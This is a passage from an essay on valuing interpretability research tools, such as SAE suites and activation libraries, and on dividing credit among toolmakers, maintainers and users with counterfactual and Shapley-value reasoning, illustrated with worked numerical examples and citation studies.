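Critics also gain credibility from testing SAEs that other people trained. If Kantamneni and colleagues had used only their own, supporters of the method could have blamed the poor results on poor training. Poor results from the SAEs that everyone was using were much harder to dismiss.

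A suite might help a field even when every project using it is a poor choice. Suppose that researchers already do 60 projects a year with a weak method, that a released suite adds 40 more, and that each project is worth 0.3 researcher-years less than its alternative. Critics publish convincing tests of the method after 8 months with the suite, or after 20 without it. If everyone then abandons the method, the field loses 8 researcher-years to the extra projects but saves 18 by ending the original ones a year earlier. That is a net gain of 10 researcher-years, before subtracting the time spent making the suite. If only half of the researchers stop, the field instead loses 5 researcher-years over the 20 months, and it breaks even if two thirds stop.

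These numbers are invented, and we do not know the real share. Google DeepMind's team moved towards other methods, but many of the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed date from 2026. Some of the researchers behind those studies may have ignored the negative results, while others may have had good reasons to continue, such as using SAEs for exploration.

### Tools that survive a change of method

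Building a library for reading activations is less risky than training a suite of SAEs, because someone who used TransformerLens or NNsight to study SAE features can use the same library to train probes or steer a model. If researchers lose interest in SAEs, Gemma Scope loses most of its users, but the libraries do not.

Suppose that a method-specific tool gains 0.3 researcher-years per project if the method works and loses 0.2 if it fails, while a general tool gains 0.1 in either case. The specific tool is the better choice only if the method has more than a 60% chance of working. If people stopped using a failed method before it did any harm, the threshold would fall to 33%. Making a method easy to test is therefore particularly important when its prospects are uncertain.

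The distinction is a matter of degree. Korznikov and colleagues used a library designed for training SAEs, but it was general enough for them to train the restricted versions they needed to criticise the method. Pythia's makers did not design it for SAEs, but both the researchers who introduced SAEs in 2023 and some critics of the method used it.

General tools also influence which questions people ask. A library for open models makes them easier to study than the most capable private models. It also makes it easier to look inside a model, even when reading its answers might be enough. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher doubted that SAEs were better for generating hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals. A library that reads activations would not correct a bias toward studying internals.

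### Was the work displaced or added?

A count of SAE papers cannot show whether they replaced other interpretability research or added to it. An evaluator could start by comparing the number of other interpretability papers published after Gemma Scope with the trend before it. If SAE papers increased by 60 in the following year while other papers fell 50 short of their trend, that would suggest that most of the new SAE work replaced other interpretability research. If other papers stayed on trend, the extra work probably came from newcomers, although their move may have reduced research in their previous fields.

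The timing of shifts in the field's questions would help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the discovery. A shift in late 2023 would point to the first SAE papers, while a further shift after July 2024, especially among people without the resources to train large SAEs, would point to the released suites. Researchers' response to the negative results in early 2025 offers another test. If those who then gave up SAEs moved to probes and steering, they might have chosen those methods earlier if SAEs had been less convenient.

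Records of what people nearly did would be more direct evidence. Funders and training programmes may have old applications that list several possible projects, and an evaluator could check whether applicants' first choices moved towards SAEs after the suites came out. Users' accounts of what they would have done instead need support from a proposal or early notes, since people disappointed with SAEs may exaggerate how good their alternatives were.

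Even clear evidence of displacement would not show that v − w was negative. To show that, the evaluator would need to compare the SAE projects with the kind of work they replaced. The evaluator could, for example, sample each from the same year, hide the dates and authors from the judges as far as possible, and ask them how many of the main results held up against strong baselines and how many were used in later research.

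## Dividing credit between toolmakers and users

Adding the counterfactual value of a library to the counterfactual values of the papers that used it would count the same findings more than once. If a finding worth 1 needed both a tool and somebody to use it, the field would have lost the finding if either had been missing. The toolmaker and the user therefore each have a counterfactual value of 1, and adding the two gives 2 for a finding worth 1.

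The sum of counterfactual values can also be too low. If circuit-tracer and EleutherAI's version were perfect substitutes, for instance, their values would add up to 0. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) makes the same point about calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other.

We can still add up one tool's effects on separate papers, as the formula for a tool does when it multiplies by n. But adding up different contributors' claims to credit for the same paper can count its value more than once. If a funder pays for both the tool and its users and adds up their reports, it will seem to have bought twice as much research as it did.

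### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among contributors with nothing left over. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. Since any particular order would be arbitrary, we take the average over every possible order. For contributor i out of m, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

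The sum covers every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of people or tools in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the value i adds to S, where v(S) is the value S could produce by itself.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of the following properties. The contributors' credits add up to the total value they produce together. Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same credit. A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets no credit. A contributor's credit for two separate projects combined is the sum of their credit for each.

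With one tool and one user, there are only two orders.

| Order | Tool adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, then user | 0 | 1 |
| User, then tool | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose n users each produce a finding worth 1 with the same tool, and each contributor's credit is the value they add, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. A user adds 1 if the tool is already there and 0 otherwise. The tool arrives before any given user in half of the orders, so each user's credit is 1/2. The tool adds 1 for each user who arrived before it. On average that is n/2 users, so the tool's credit is n/2. The credits sum to n/2 + n × 1/2 = n, the total value of the findings.

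With two interchangeable tools, a user adds 1 if at least one tool has already arrived. This happens in two-thirds of the orders, so each user gets 2/3. A tool adds 1 for each user who has already arrived, but only if it comes before the other tool. For any given user, "user, tool A, tool B" is one of six equally likely orders, so tool A gets 1/6 per user, or n/6 altogether, and so does tool B. The total is again 2 × n/6 + n × 2/3 = n, although removing either tool alone would not reduce the total value.

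In general, each of k interchangeable tools gets n ÷ (k × (k + 1)). The next table shows the results for 100 users.

| Interchangeable tools | Credit per tool | Credit per user | Loss if one tool disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0 |

These cases assume that users would have produced nothing without a tool. If a user's work with the tool is worth 1, but they would otherwise have done work worth 0.6, the tool adds only 0.4. Splitting that gain equally gives the toolmaker 0.2 and the user 0.8. In the terms used earlier, a toolmaker with one user gets half of v − w, not half of v.

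### Sempere's argument and the replies

Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. Each could instead fund a separate project that produces 10. If both choose P, each has a counterfactual value of 15, which is higher than 10, but together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

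This is mainly a coordination problem. If Alice knows that Bob will fund his separate project, then by counterfactual reasoning she should fund hers, because her donation to P would achieve nothing. She chooses wrongly only if she and Bob each expect the other to choose P.

The follow-up *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a reply from the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can now add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding something else. If she compares her Shapley value of 7.5 for P with 10, she will choose the worse option. Ord suggests treating people who have already committed as part of the background and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open. If Alice's decision is the only one left, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value.

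Sempere objects that this makes Alice easy to manipulate, since Bob can commit early to his favourite charity to attract her money. A group of researchers could similarly release half a library so that finishing it looks like the best use of everyone else's time. Alice should therefore be careful with people she will deal with again, but if Bob's payment was a one-off, she should still choose the project that does more good.

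Philosophy Now presents a related case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save 100 lives together, but the rescue fails if any of them leaves. One of the four could save 50 lives alone somewhere else. An equal share of the 100 is 25, so a rescuer who compared that share with the 50 would leave, and 50 more people would die.

Sempere points out that the Shapley value gives the right answer here if the calculation includes the rescuer's ability to save 50 people alone. The rescuer then adds 50 when joining first, second or third, and 100 when joining last, for an average of 62.5, compared with 50 for leaving. The same correction gives Alice 12.5 for completing P and 10 for her alternative. But in both examples, the options differ only in what the whole group achieves, and any increase in that total raises each member's Shapley value by an equal share. Choosing the option with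 the higher Shapley value is therefore an indirect way of choosing the one with the better outcome, since counterfactual reasoning compares the outcomes directly.

Uncertainty makes the choice harder. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values with the example of three teams that each have a 50% chance of developing a vaccine. If all three try, each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their expected counterfactual values add up to 37.5% of the vaccine's value. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, but teams that decide by their own counterfactual value might all give up.

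One commenter replied with a case in which the Shapley value leads to too much work. Suppose three teams can each make one attempt, success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 for one or two attempts and 1 for three. Each team has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so if every team with a positive value goes ahead, the third attempt lowers the expected net value by 1. With counterfactual reasoning, the third team would stop, but if each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, nobody tries. The commenter suggests that the teams talk and agree on who will try. This seems right for interpretability, where so few groups can train a large SAE suite that they could ask about each other's plans.

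### Choosing and rewarding

People may disagree less about these measures if they separate deciding what to do next from rewarding what others have done. Sempere makes a similar distinction in his follow-up and warns that Shapley values are an imperfect way to assign praise or incentives.

Someone deciding whether to write a second library should use its counterfactual value. If the first library already meets the needs of all 100 users, an identical one adds nothing, even though its maker would have a Shapley value of 16.7. But if a committee is awarding a prize for finished work, it would be unfair to give both makers nothing because either library would have been enough. Splitting the toolmakers' share equally, as the Shapley value does, would be more sensible.

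Rewards also affect whether teams build tools. Suppose each tool costs 3 units to build and a funder pays toolmakers their Shapley values. A fifth identical tool would earn 3.3 and a sixth only 2.4, so five teams would have a reason to build one. Together they would spend 15 units, although one tool costing 3 would have been enough. Paying only counterfactual value can lead to too little building, because a team that fears a rival may decide not to start.

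A funder could instead base the reward on what the builders could reasonably have known when they began. If they had a 50% chance of being the only team, the expected counterfactual value of a tool with 100 users was equivalent to serving 50 users, whether or not a rival later appeared. Sempere suggests averaging Shapley values over possible outcomes in a similar way. Both methods require an honest estimate of the chances, and the builders have an incentive to understate how many rivals they knew about.

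### Who counts as a contributor?

Suppose one team built a tool for 100 users, and a second team could have built the same tool but did something else. If we leave the second team out of the calculation, the builders get 50. If we include it, the calculation is the same as for two interchangeable tools, and each team gets 16.7. Sempere has a similar example of a job worth 100 with two equally good applicants. The employer gets 66.7 and each applicant gets 16.7, including the one who never does the job.

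Using Shapley values to reward toolmakers raises a serious difficulty about whether to include potential rivals who could have made the tool instead. Including them accounts for the toolmaker's replaceability but gives the rivals credit for work they didn't do, while leaving them out treats the tool as irreplaceable.

The result also depends on how we group people. If three programmers were all necessary for a tool with one user, counting them as a team gives the team 1/2, while counting them separately gives them 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total. Grouping has the opposite effect on rivals. The makers of two interchangeable tools get n/3 between them when counted separately but n/2 when counted as a team. In Sempere's example of a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated, the charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 if we count the government as ten necessary agencies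 instead of one.

Shapley values also don't depend on effort. If a student would never have heard of a library without a friend's recommendation, the friend, the student and the library's author each get a third of the credit for the student's finding. An evaluator could exclude the friend, but would then need a rule for whom to exclude, because other people, such as Python's developers, were necessary too.

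Even with an agreed list of contributors, we would need to know what every group of them could have produced. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, and 30 can form over a billion. A computer can approximate Shapley values well from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join, but somebody still has to supply the value of each group in the sample. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate the problem with two farmers moving a lump of rock too heavy for one. The farmers can calculate their Shapley values because they know exactly what one person and two people can lift. Côté and Steuwer argue that donors rarely have such knowledge about charities that work for social change.

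Evaluators of research tools rarely know what each combination of contributors would have produced. For example, nobody knows what Govindan and colleagues would have found about dates with circuit-tracer but without Neuronpedia, or with released transcoders but no program for tracing circuits. Realistically, evaluators would have to combine the contributors into three or four broad groups and ask users about the few combinations they can imagine.

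### A chain of tools

Consider a paper worth 1 whose authors used a library to study SAEs that someone else had trained on a model suite. Suppose there would have been no paper if either the suite or the authors had been missing. Without the library, the authors would have written their own code and produced a paper worth 0.8. Without the SAEs, they would have done a simpler study worth 0.2, and the library would have made no difference to it.

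| Contributor | Credit if each claims the whole paper | Counterfactual value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suite | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| SAEs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Library | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Paper's authors | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A quick way to calculate the last column is to split each portion of the paper's value equally among the contributors it needs. The first 0.2 needs only the suite and the authors, so each gets 0.1. The next 0.6 also needs the SAEs, so each of the three gets 0.2. The final 0.2 needs all four contributors, so each gets 0.05.

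If each of the four contributors to 100 papers like this one claimed all of them, their reports would add up to 400 papers. A longer chain of contributors would inflate the total further. The library's claim would be the most exaggerated, at five times its counterfactual value. Funders should therefore avoid comparing a report that counts whole papers with one that divides credit for them, because the more careful toolmaker will look less effective.

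*Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (Katz and Smith, 2014) proposes a way to pass credit for a paper down to the tools behind it without increasing the total. Whoever registers a paper or program also registers a list of its contributors and components, with weights that add up to 100%. In the paper's example, a program's three developers get 50%, 20% and 10%, and the four libraries it needs get 5% each. When another paper uses the program, its author keeps 75% of the credit and gives the program 25%, so the program's lead developer gets 12.5% and each library gets 1.25%.

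This scheme prevents double counting, but the weights are a matter of opinion. If the paper had needed all eight of these people and libraries, each would have a Shapley value of 12.5%, which is ten times the share the scheme gave each library and a sixth of the share it gave the paper's author. Katz and Smith leave each discipline to decide how authors should set the weights. Authors have a motive to give their tools too little credit, because that leaves more for themselves.

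*Software and Dependencies in Research Citation Graphs* (2019) suggests calculating the weights from the code instead, for example from how often a program calls each of its dependencies. This would be harder to manipulate, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. An interpretability experiment may load a set of SAEs once but make thousands of calls to a function that prints progress messages.

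### Citations and authorship

Researchers give credit mainly through citations, and each item in a reference list gets one full citation, however long the list is. Adding up citations therefore inflates total credit, just as counting a whole paper for each contributor does. Citations reward tools that people use directly and remember to name, and many users forget. *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019) acknowledges that authors cite only the package they use directly, but treats passing credit to its dependencies as a separate problem from citation.

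Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Open Source Software*, took the software mentioned in 2.4 million biomedical papers and traced the other packages it needed. In the three software collections they studied, 5% to 14% of the resulting packages were not mentioned in any of the papers. These figures underestimate how much credit based on mentions would miss, because a package with one mention may support thousands of studies. But a program may require a package for a function that no biologist uses, so a dependency alone does not show that the research needed the package.

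Authorship helps a career more than a citation does. Toolmakers can get it by publishing an article about their tool, as the makers of Pythia and Gemma Scope did, which rewards them for releasing something new. They can also co-author a user's paper, which rewards close help with a particular study. Neither method gives them authorship credit for the work of users they never meet. Making them authors of every paper that uses the tool would be a poor solution, because authors are supposed to take responsibility for a paper's claims. Toolmakers who demanded authorship in return for access would also recreate the obstacle biologists faced when laboratories traded cell lines for co-authorship.

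Even people who write code for a specific paper may not become authors. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) matched each research article's authors with the accounts of people who contributed to its code. In 28.6% of the articles, at least one code contributor was not an author. Some of these cases are probably errors. The matching program found 95% of true matches in testing, so for an article with three authors who wrote code, it would have about a 14% chance of missing at least one. Other contributors may have corrected only a line or two.

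The same study found that researchers who contributed code more often had lower h-indices, even after adjusting for how many papers they had published, their field and their usual position in the author list. (Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) This may be because coding takes time away from work that attracts citations. It may also be because younger researchers do more of the coding, and their papers have had less time to collect citations. Adjusting for the number of papers only partly corrects for this age difference.

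Many journals now publish statements of what each author contributed. CRediT, a widely used standard for these statements, includes a role for software. A statement can therefore show that the third author wrote all the code, which readers couldn't learn from the order of names. It usually doesn't distinguish an afternoon's programming from a year's. It also normally covers only the people who worked on that paper, so it leaves out whoever wrote a software library the paper used, unless they are also an author.

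### Credit for maintenance

All three practices work badly for maintainers. An article published when a tool is released cannot list someone who joins three years later, as Jonah Larson did with TransformerLens. Every later citation of that article credits the original authors, even when the person citing it could not have used the tool without recent repairs.

Suppose that in a library's fifth year, 100 users each produce a finding worth 1, and that the library would have stopped working without that year's maintenance. Each finding needs the original author, the maintainer and the user, so each of them gets a third of the credit for it. The original author and the maintainer therefore have Shapley values of 33.3 each. If another maintainer could have taken over after three months, the first one's counterfactual value would be about 25. The maintainer would get no credit from citations to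 the original article.

Brown, Druskat and colleagues recommend that software projects publish a citation file describing the project and its direct dependencies. If maintainers updated the names in the file with each version, and users cited the version they ran, credit would at least reach the people currently doing the work. But it would still tend to go to visible changes. When a maintainer catches a silent bug before release, users have nothing to cite and may never learn that their results were at risk.

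Funders can pay for this work directly, as the Long-Term Future Fund did for TransformerLens, without waiting for citations. They could then judge a maintainer partly by rerunning a sample of old experiments on the latest version and checking whether the results have changed.
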